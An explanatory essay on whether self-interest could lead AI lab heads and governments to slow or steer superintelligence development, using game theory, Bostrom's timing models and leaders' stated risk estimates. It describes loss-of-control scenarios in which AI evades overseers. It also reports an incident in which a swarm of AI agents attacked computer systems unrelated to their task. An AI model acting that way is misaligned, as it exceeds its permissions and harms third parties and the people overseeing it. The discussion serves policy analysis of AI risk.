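# Whether self-interest can lead AI developers and governments to slow or steer dangerous development

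## The argument and what it assumes

The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of mental work. Many AI researchers think such a system could escape human control and kill everyone. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. If that happened, the people who built the system would die or lose power along with everyone else. This supports an argument for restraint based on self-interest rather than conscience: the people who set the pace of AI want to live, so once they understand what they are building, they will slow down or build something safer.

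An uncontrolled superintelligence might be a shared catastrophe, a disaster that harms the developer that caused it as well as its rivals. Few industrial dangers are like this. The owner of a polluting factory can move upwind, for example, but the developer of an uncontrolled superintelligence might have nowhere to go.

That disaster would come from people losing control of an AI system that acts against their interests. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines this risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system evades or opposes the people who oversee it, from passive loss of control. In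 the passive form, companies and governments hand over important decisions because they trust the systems and fear falling behind, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. The difference matters to a selfish person because a hostile system might kill its makers, while a company head might live comfortably for years after a passive loss of control, keeping the title but having no real say in decisions.

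The strongest version of the argument is in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The argument is that nobody is close to making a superintelligence do what its operators intend, so building one is suicide for whoever does it. A government that understood this would have no reason to hurry, and fear would lead it to sign a treaty and help enforce it. On this account, even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. Miotti (2026), head of the campaign group ControlAI, likewise holds in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building superintelligence.

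This version of the argument requires hardly any trust, because a rival who cheats also dies. It requires almost no altruism beyond leaders' fear for their children, which is already concern for someone else. But it works only if leaders strongly believe in the danger. The page concedes that a state that saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power, and a 5% chance of killing everyone, might be reckless enough to try, though it denies that those are the real odds.

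### Katja Grace's two essays

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, made an early and careful version of the argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). At the time, many of the people around her who feared extinction from AI hoped to make it safe by technical means and dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. Grace argued that they had the incentives wrong. She pointed out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand without a treaty, because almost nobody gains by eating it. If AI poses a large enough risk within our lifetimes to be "net bad for any particular individual", then not building it resembles not eating sand, and spreading good information could be most of what is needed to stop people building it.

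The argument depends on the danger being that large, and Grace left open whether it is. She noted that even if it is, irrational people and people with unusual values would remain a problem. She also gave a selfish reason to hurry. Someone who expects advanced AI to bring very long lives may hate the thought of dying just before it arrives.

Her 2023 essay in Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, made the case to a general audience. She wrote that one side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because Bob might, and he thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob. The essay also complicates the appeal to self-interest by noting that most people do not much care whether Meta beats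 Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal.

By 2026 the idea had reached AI developers themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that pacing AI as models grow more capable is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Three small games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help analyze whether AI is an arms race. In the payoff tables below, A chooses a row and B chooses a column, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers follow from rules in Grace's 2022 essay. Racing subtracts one unit from a side's payoff, a side that races alone takes all ten units the other owns, and a catastrophe subtracts ten units from each side.

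Suppose first that any racing at all brings certain catastrophe. Grace calls this the suicide race.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| **A races** | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

If B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing and −11 by racing. If B races, A faces disaster whatever it does, but pausing at least saves the unit. The same reasoning applies to B, so both pause. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is also the sand case, and the situation Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

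Now take the catastrophe away. What remains is an ordinary arms race, and a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Racing is better for A whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 9 by racing and 0 by holding back; if B races, A gets −1 by racing and −10 by holding back. The only equilibrium is for both to race and lose one unit each, though both would prefer to stay at 0. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes a table of this type to people who want their own side to race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) and disputes it.

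Between the two lies the case where racing brings catastrophe half the time.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Racing alone now averages −1, since A nets 9 half the time and −11 the other half. So A does best to pause if B pauses (0 against −1) and to race if B races (−6 against −10). This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. A will pause only if it expects B to pause too, even though it fears the catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma.

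Which game the players are in depends on *p*, the probability of catastrophe if anyone races. Racing alone has a payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which drops below zero once *p* passes 45%. Against a rival who is already racing, joining in has a payoff of −1 − 10*p* and pausing has a payoff of −10, so racing is the better choice until *p* reaches 90%. Grace says that her numbers are made up and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of the research. If extinction is a loss of 1,000 units instead of ten, the first threshold falls from 45% to just under 1%. The second stays at 90%, so even a player terrified of extinction may still race, because under these rules a rival who races creates all the danger alone and A's pause makes nobody safer.

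Both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt assume that each side prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race. But a side that badly wants what AI might bring, and thinks the danger is small, may prefer that everyone race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calls this ordering Deadlock. In a Deadlock, the sides share no wish to stop that an agreement could protect.

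### Five assumptions

The short argument ("they will die too, therefore they will stop") combines several claims. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| What the argument assumes | What would test it | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The present path endangers the decision-maker personally | The size and timing of the risk to one person | Working out whether delay serves one person's interest |
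| 2. The decision-maker can come to believe this | What such people believe now, and what changes their minds | Finding out what decision-makers believe and want; Putting the case to a decision-maker |
| 3. They would lose more from the danger than they gain from speed | The value of delay to one person, and the behavior of people who faced risks of their own making | Working out whether delay serves one person's interest; Evidence from people who were personally exposed to the danger; Changing what decision-makers stand to lose |
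| 4. Their own restraint lowers the danger, although rivals exist | Games with a rival, and past cases of shared danger | Allowing for a rival: when pausing pays for both sides; Allowing for hidden progress and repeated choices; Evidence from industries and states that faced shared disasters |
| 5. They have the power to act | What happened when people in charge tried | What AI companies have done when they saw the danger |

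*To Dario and Daniella Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah*, an open letter on the forum LessWrong to founders of Anthropic, asks them to shut their lab voluntarily. One commenter replies that quitting would cut a recipient's chance of becoming a permanent world dictator from 3.3% to zero, but asks how it would reduce the chance of extinction. A founder could accept the first three assumptions in full and still keep working because they doubt the fourth.

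The second assumption also has a gap. Grace found that people are often convinced intellectually without acting on it, so agreement in conversation is weak evidence of a change in behavior. She was hopeful about the fifth assumption. She guessed that persuading the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, but said she had little evidence for this. Staff at those labs seem less sure that one firm's leaders could bring one about. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

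### Who decides, and what they stand to lose

A decision-maker is a person whose choices can change the pace or direction of the most advanced AI: a company head, board member, large investor, leading researcher, minister or head of government. Self-interest covers that person's own survival, health, wealth, rank, power, reputation and legal safety. All decision-makers have the same stake in survival, but their other interests differ considerably by position.

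People usually aim the self-interest argument at company heads, for whom money may be the weakest motive. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, argues that they already have plenty of money and are driven by rivalry. Each believes that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI and that the world would be best served if his own company won. Part of this rivalry is about rank and power. The rest is a sincere (possibly mistaken) concern for the world, which an appeal to his own survival does not address. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, another page of the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, repeats stories of founders so scared of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that they felt they had to start their own companies.

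Concern for health can also be a reason to develop AI faster. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, and survived an early-stage cancer himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives this as a reason he personally feels the urgency of AI's medical promise, though he also calls for slowing down.

Investors and board members have wealth at stake and may face legal liability. An investor with shares in several labs has less reason to care which of them wins, and so perhaps less reason to want a race. Researchers have their reputations at stake, and they are also drawn to what Grace describes as a deep and interesting intellectual project. They can also resign, which gives them some power over a lab that depends on them.

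The interests of ministers and heads of government can differ from those of the state. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a model to find conditions under which a halt serves a state's own interest, which they take to be mainly survival, prosperity and position among other states. They acknowledge that a governing party also wants to stay in office, and that a four-year election cycle rewards short-term choices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might also accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

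### Slowing and steering

How much the argument must achieve depends on what kind of slowdown it is meant to justify. The milder kind is pacing, which holds back the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The stronger kind is a moratorium, or halt. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports an intermediate proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. A sixty-year-old who hopes that AI will cure the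 diseases of old age would have much more to lose from a delay of fourteen years than from one of two.

Steering changes which AI designs people choose, how they test them, and what they use them for. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the question is how to build AI as well as whether to, since the size of the risk depends on the builders' choices. Similarly, Grace suggested in 2022 that research effort could go into narrow medical systems instead of general-purpose agents. People might then get much of the longevity they hope for without building agents that could kill them.

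Steering development conflicts less with self-interest than slowing it does, because the decision-maker keeps more of what they want. The company can keep selling, its head can still hope to be first, and the cures may still come in time. A company can also start steering without waiting for anyone else, as Amodei did when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with access like an employee's). His proposed limits on the rate of progress, however, need the whole industry and some help from government.

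Steering development can still put a company at a disadvantage. Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on capability, since checks and staged releases take time, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind. There is a deeper disagreement about what safety work can achieve. Amodei thinks that careful training and inspection can change whether people lose control of a model, while Miotti thinks no technical solution is in sight for systems vastly smarter than people. If Miotti is right, a decision-maker who steers development instead of stopping it gives up less but is still likely to die as a result.

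## Working out whether delay serves one person's interest

A person who cares only about staying alive can lose if AI arrives too early, because it may kill them, or too late, because they may die of something it would have cured. Whether they should want a slowdown depends on their age and health, how likely AI is to kill them, how fast safety work reduces that risk, and how much longer they would live if AI development went well.

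In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease might live for some months without an operation, with a small chance of dying each day. The operation could kill them at once, but if it succeeds they gain many healthy years. They could also wait for a better surgeon and risk dying first. Bostrom thinks this comparison is fairer than the usual one with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence still die, at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

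He counts only people alive now, so his analysis is close to the one a selfish person would do. He warns that it does not support any particular policy by itself.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left (he subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73). If the launch succeeds, new medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *p* as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

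(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *p* below about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years to the average life, the threshold drops to 33%. If those years are also twice as good as life today, it rises to 67%.

The same calculation works for one person. Let *R* be the years they have left and *L* their life expectancy after a successful launch. Launching now beats never launching if (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *R*, which means *p* must be less than 1 − *R*/*L*. For a 60-year-old with 25 years left, the thresholds are as follows.

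| Life expectancy after success (*L*) | Launching now beats never launching if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 17% |
| 50 years | 50% |
| 1,400 years | 98% |

Twenty-five more years is a little optimistic for an average American aged 60. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, which reproduces Social Security figures for 2021, lists 20.4 more years for a man of that age and 23.7 for a woman. A rich person with good doctors might reasonably expect more.

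The *p* in this calculation is the chance that the launch kills this particular person. Their p(doom) may be higher, since it usually includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone, and a passive loss of control might kill nobody. But death is the worst outcome in the model, and a person at the mercy of a hostile system, or of whoever controls an obedient one, might fare worse.

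### Launching now or a year from now

Hardly any decision-maker has to choose between now and never. More often they have to decide whether to take a bit longer. Suppose a person has a chance *m* of dying from other causes during the next year, and a year of safety work would lower the risk from *p* to *p*′. Waiting improves their chance of reaching the long life on the far side if

(1 − *m*) × (1 − *p*′) > 1 − *p*

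If launching now carries a 20% risk of killing a person (*p*), their chance of survival is 80%. With a yearly mortality of 1% (*m*), waiting a year gives them the same chance if the risk at launch falls to about 19.2% (*p*′), so waiting improves their odds if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. At 6% mortality, the break-even risk is about 14.9%, a cut of about 5 points. As a rule of thumb, the cut has to exceed *m* × (1 − *p*).

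The life expectancies in the Florida Department of Children and Families table imply a yearly mortality of about 1.4% for a man of 60 and 0.9% for a woman of the same age. At 76, the figures are 4.4% and 3.1%. A mortality of 6% is typical of a man of about 80, or of a younger person with a serious illness. These figures reflect 2021, a pandemic year, so current mortality is probably a bit lower. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023 gives a male life expectancy at birth of 75.8 years, up from 73.5 in 2021.

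The same person can therefore reject a permanent ban and still want a short delay. If success brings 1,400 years of life and the risk is 20%, launching now gives 1,120 expected years. Never launching leaves the 60-year-old with 25, a loss of about 1,095. Waiting one year at 1% mortality loses only about 11 expected years (1% of 1,120), while each percentage point of risk that the wait removes adds about 14. The prospect of a very long life is a reason to reject a permanent ban, but also a reason to launch carefully. Bostrom's 97% is therefore an argument against a permanent moratorium and has little bearing on pacing.

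The longer the delay, the more it must reduce the risk to serve a person's interest. On the 2021 figures, a man of 60 has about a 3% chance of dying within two years and a 27% chance of dying within fourteen. If launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing him, a two-year delay must bring that risk below about 17.6% to serve his interest. By this calculation, a delay until 2040, which the AI Futures Project has proposed, would not serve his interest even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe, because he has a 73% chance of surviving the wait and an 80% chance of surviving a launch today. A woman of 60 has an 82% chance of surviving the wait, so the delay would serve her interest only if it cut the risk to about 2%.

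This shortcut leaves out, among other things, the year of ordinary life that the person gets by waiting. That year hardly matters next to 1,400 years, but it matters a great deal if AI would add only decades. With *L* at 50 years, a 20% risk and 1% mortality, a year's delay reduces the person's expected years after launch by 0.4 but provides almost one full year before it, so they should wait even if safety work achieves nothing. If success would still bring 50 years whenever it came, the best time for them to launch is when their yearly mortality reaches 2.5%, at about 69 for an American man and 74 for an American woman.

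The shortcut also assumes that nobody else launches during the extra year, that people spend the year on safety, and that the world gets no more dangerous in the meantime. Competition from rivals changes the answer enough to require separate game-theory models.

### Safety progress and the value of distant years

Bostrom's next model lets the person choose any launch date while safety work shrinks the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Call yearly mortality *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, and let *r* be the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Expected years of life are greatest if the launch happens once the risk has come down to

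(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

For his average person, *m*₀ is 2.5% (one in 40) and *m*₁ is 0.07%. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the launch should happen when the risk falls to 18.6%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years if it starts at 50%. If the risk halves every year, the launch should wait until it falls to 3.4%, because each month of waiting removes more of the risk. If safety work makes no progress, waiting has no benefit, and the choice is between launching now and never launching.

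He then adds three refinements. Discounting gives a year of life less weight the further away it is. Quality of life allows for life after a successful launch being better as well as longer. Diminishing value means ten extra years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. He points out that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot. These are some of the best delays from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where each row keeps the refinements of the rows above it.

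| | Risk starts at 20%, shrinks by a tenth a year | Risk starts at 50%, shrinks by a tenth a year | Risk starts at 20%, halves each year | Risk starts at 50%, halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |
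| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |

Most of these delays are a few years long, but they are much longer when the risk is high and safety work is slow. With a starting risk of 80% that shrinks by only 1% a year, and a 3% discount rate, the best delay is about 76 years, which is longer than most living adults have left to live.

Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between now and never than on these delays. At 3% a year, the average person's 40 years are worth about 18 years of life today, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33. The threshold for launching therefore drops from 97% to about 44%. Anyone who hears the 97% figure should ask whether they really care about the year 3000 as much as about next year. If they don't, the figure isn't theirs. (Impatience can also work the other way. If life after a launch would be far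 better than life today, an impatient person wants it sooner.)

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to AGI. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help make itself safer. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first in that stage, then diminishing returns.

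In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk shrinks by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. Someone who starts with a risk of 20% should then pause for about nine months, and someone who starts at 50% should pause for 1.3 years. If they could also control how fast AGI arrives, both would do best to get it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then slowing down before using it widely.

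Tests make a pause more useful because they can show when to end it. With regular safety tests in this scenario, the average delay after AGI grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from about 20% to 17%. Even a purely selfish developer should want good tests, if the developer is willing to act on a bad result.

The advice to build quickly and pause before launch depends on a clear gap between having the system and launching it. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment of launch. If the system becomes dangerous while its developer is still studying it or using it to build the next one, whoever rushed to build it has already taken much of the risk. A late pause also requires a lead over competitors, and he thinks any lead today is a matter of months.

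He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Hardware might keep improving during it, making progress sudden afterwards, or a temporary moratorium might become permanent. The second risk matters a lot to a selfish person who believes the 1,400-year figure. Our 60-year-old loses about 11 expected years from a one-year pause, but would lose 1,095 from a permanent ban. Even a 2% chance of the pause becoming permanent would mean an expected loss of about 22 years, twice as much as from the pause itself. Someone who reasons this way might oppose an open-ended pause but agree to one with a fixed end date.

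### How age and health change the answer

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence earlier than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If the risk from launching shrinks by a tenth each year, his rule says that a person with a yearly mortality of 1% should wait until it falls to about 8%, while someone with a mortality of 6% should launch at about 36%. Mortality rises with age, so a healthy person who waits gradually becomes willing to accept a higher risk.

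Most people who run AI companies or governments are rich and get excellent medical care. If only years of life matter, they are among the people with the most reason to be patient. But Bostrom notes that some people have private reasons to hurry, such as glory, profit or influence, and these reasons are common among people with power over AI.

The same mathematics shows how far a selfish person's interest can differ from humanity's. Bostrom mentions an earlier model that weighs the one-time risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk of extinction from everything else. Suppose this background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work again cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year. Someone who wants humanity to survive should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1%. A selfish person with a yearly mortality of 1% should launch once it falls to about 8%, because their own death in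 any year is ten times as likely as human extinction from other causes. A government that fears nuclear war or its own overthrow has a similar reason to accept a larger AI risk.

Better safety techniques could therefore sometimes make things worse. If a new technique lowers the risk from 12% to 7%, a selfish developer who would have waited may go ahead, although humanity would be better off waiting until the risk fell to 1%.

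### If AI brings wealth instead of years

AI might offer faster economic growth as well as longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for that growth. In his main model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The model maximizes the welfare of the whole population, but it treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of people, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Its results are therefore also a rough guide to how much risk one selfish person should accept.

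The results depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. When γ is 2 or more, satisfaction has an upper limit. The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and AI halves mortality | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
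| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At γ = 3, even infinite wealth does not justify a 3% risk of death, but halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year justifies a risk of about 25%. Extra years of life can directly offset a risk of death because the two are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units", whereas extra consumption adds little to the welfare of someone who already has plenty.

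Jones adds that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor ones, because each year of their lives is worth so much to them. In his formula, with γ = 2, an American with average consumption should accept a risk of death of up to 7.1% in exchange for infinite consumption, while someone who already consumes ten times the average should accept only about 0.7%. Money is therefore a poor reason for a wealthy decision-maker to risk death, and a selfish case for hurrying has to rest on longer life, or on rank and power, which the model leaves out.

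Houlden (2024), also titled *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to allow for economic growth without AI and for pauses that make AI safer. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks.

A selfish person who doesn't want to slow AI down should still be willing to pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed, so his analysis supports steering more directly than delay. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. After allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. The exceptions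 mostly combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

### Objections

Many people would give up years of their own life for their children. Bostrom agrees that a grandparent might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but adds that younger people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out across a population, but they may not for one decision-maker. Suppose a woman of 60 has a yearly mortality of 1%, her parents are dead, and she cares as much about her 25-year-old daughter's life as about her own. The average mortality of the two is about half of hers. At a 20% risk, she should therefore wait a year if doing so cuts the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, instead of the 0.8 she would require if she considered only her own life. Her concern for her daughter is not strictly self-interest, but anyone trying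 to persuade her should take it into account.

People also care about things that will outlast them. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that Bostrom's focus on well-being leaves out most of what people want, including the survival of future generations. He suggests that ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, would find the question absurd and wouldn't name a percentage. He also objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and dreads policymakers taking it literally. Bostrom has replied that he does not consider this narrow viewpoint the whole truth, and that it is worth working out what follows from one part of ethics at a time.

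The reply is reasonable, but a little concern for the future changes his results a lot. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% a year. By his formula, a selfish person should wait nearly nine years and launch at a risk of 32%, with a life expectancy of 774 years. Someone willing to sacrifice a tenth of those years for people not yet born could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16%. Near the selfish optimum, extra delay reduces the person's life expectancy only slightly but lowers the risk a lot, so even a decision-maker with modest concern for future people could want a much longer delay than a purely selfish one.

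Others doubt that superintelligence would extend life so dramatically, or that the treatments would reach everyone. Suppose our 60-year-old sees only a 10% chance that a successful launch would bring 1,400 years, and otherwise expects it to add nothing. Her risk threshold for launching now rather than never is still 85%, because a 10% chance of 1,400 years is worth 140 years on average. If she also discounts future years at 3%, the threshold falls to about 11%, so a sceptic who cares less about distant centuries has little selfish reason to take a large risk.

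Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI already exists and the starting risk is 50%. The best pause then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality first falls to the level he expects after a successful launch. He says that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people for later revival, would be a reason to wait longer. Funding that research should therefore appeal to a selfish person who fears both death and AI.

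The most unsettling objection starts from the paper's footnote 21, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. The simple model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with long lives for the rest. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet it is better than the first for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it guarantees survivors who could have descendants. Critics conclude that anyone who rejects the second option should also reject the first.

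Bostrom has answered that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that this does not make the risk acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that a lottery would leave survivors and victims with drastically unequal lives. The objection is strong against using the model to set policy for everybody. It doesn't change the calculation for a purely selfish person, who would see no difference between the lottery and the launch as long as their own chance of dying was the same.

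## Finding out what decision-makers believe and want

The self-interest argument depends on decision-makers believing that AI could kill them personally, and public statements about AI risk rarely express that belief. As Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, estimates of "doom" can cover the collapse of civilization or a loss of control as well as extinction. A company head who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% may therefore expect to survive most of the outcomes included in that estimate.

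A statement shows belief in a personal danger only if it makes clear who would die and by when. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made one of the clearest such statements in September 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him as writing that AI "could kill all humans" and that he puts the chance above 10% "within the next decade". That includes him, and he could normally expect to live through that decade. Amodei's best-known estimate, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, is less specific. He gives a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", without saying when or how many people would die. If half of those outcomes would kill him, his personal risk is between 5% and 12.5%.

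People's private actions are often better evidence of what they believe than their public statements. In 2016 Sam Altman told the New Yorker that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur he could fly to. An attack by AI was one of the scenarios he mentioned. He evidently thought the danger could affect him, but he seems to have thought he might survive it by leaving. Someone who still believes that has less reason to slow down.

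In conversation, it helps to ask a decision-maker what they expect to happen to their own family, and how that expectation would change if their company stopped work tomorrow. Someone who answers "not at all" to the second question may be frightened and still see no selfish reason to stop.

### What the heads of AI companies have said

Altman accepts that AI could end human civilization but won't say how likely he thinks that is. In October 2026 he told Vanity Fair that the chance is "non-zero", according to 赵's *Altman深度访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview. The same month he told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, but not a serious loss of control, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. In July he had called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" and refused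 to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). "Very low" could mean 0.1% or 5%, which makes a large difference to whether waiting serves his interest. His older statements were more alarming. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us".

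Musk usually puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. Senator Ted Cruz repeated that figure in September 2026 and said Musk had told it to him (TMZ, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%*, 2026). *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (新浪网, 2026) reports that Musk did not deny the danger when The Economist asked him in July whether his estimate was still in that range. In August, he told employees that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control (Landymore, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, 2026). That is consistent with his estimate only if he thinks people would probably survive losing control.

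Amodei's 10% to 25% range dates from 2023. In September 2025 he said at an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". When he called for pacing in 2026, he relied mainly on recent events. In one, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is different from fearing his own death.

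Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also avoids putting a number on the risk from AI. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he said that the risk was definitely not zero and probably not negligible, but that a figure would imply precision nobody has. In 2018 he placed himself "in the middle" on existential risk, according to AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reports that he described the present as a "precious window before AGI arrives".

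Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has sounded the least worried of the five. In 2017 he called talk of doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In his July 2025 memo on "personal superintelligence", he conceded that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns" and promised to address them rigorously, but he gave no probability and did not mention extinction.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Musk and Zuckerberg did not, although two months earlier Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The three company heads who signed the statement were willing to use the word "extinction"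 in public, but their signatures don't show how likely they thought it was, and the statement didn't commit signers to any action.

### What heads of government have said

Much less is known about heads of government. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that it must be safe, reliable and controllable. Xi plainly cares about control, but when Chinese officials call a technology "controllable" they can also mean that the state controls what the technology publishes, or that China does not depend on foreign suppliers for it. His use of the word is therefore weak evidence that he fears superintelligence, and even weaker evidence that he fears for his own life.

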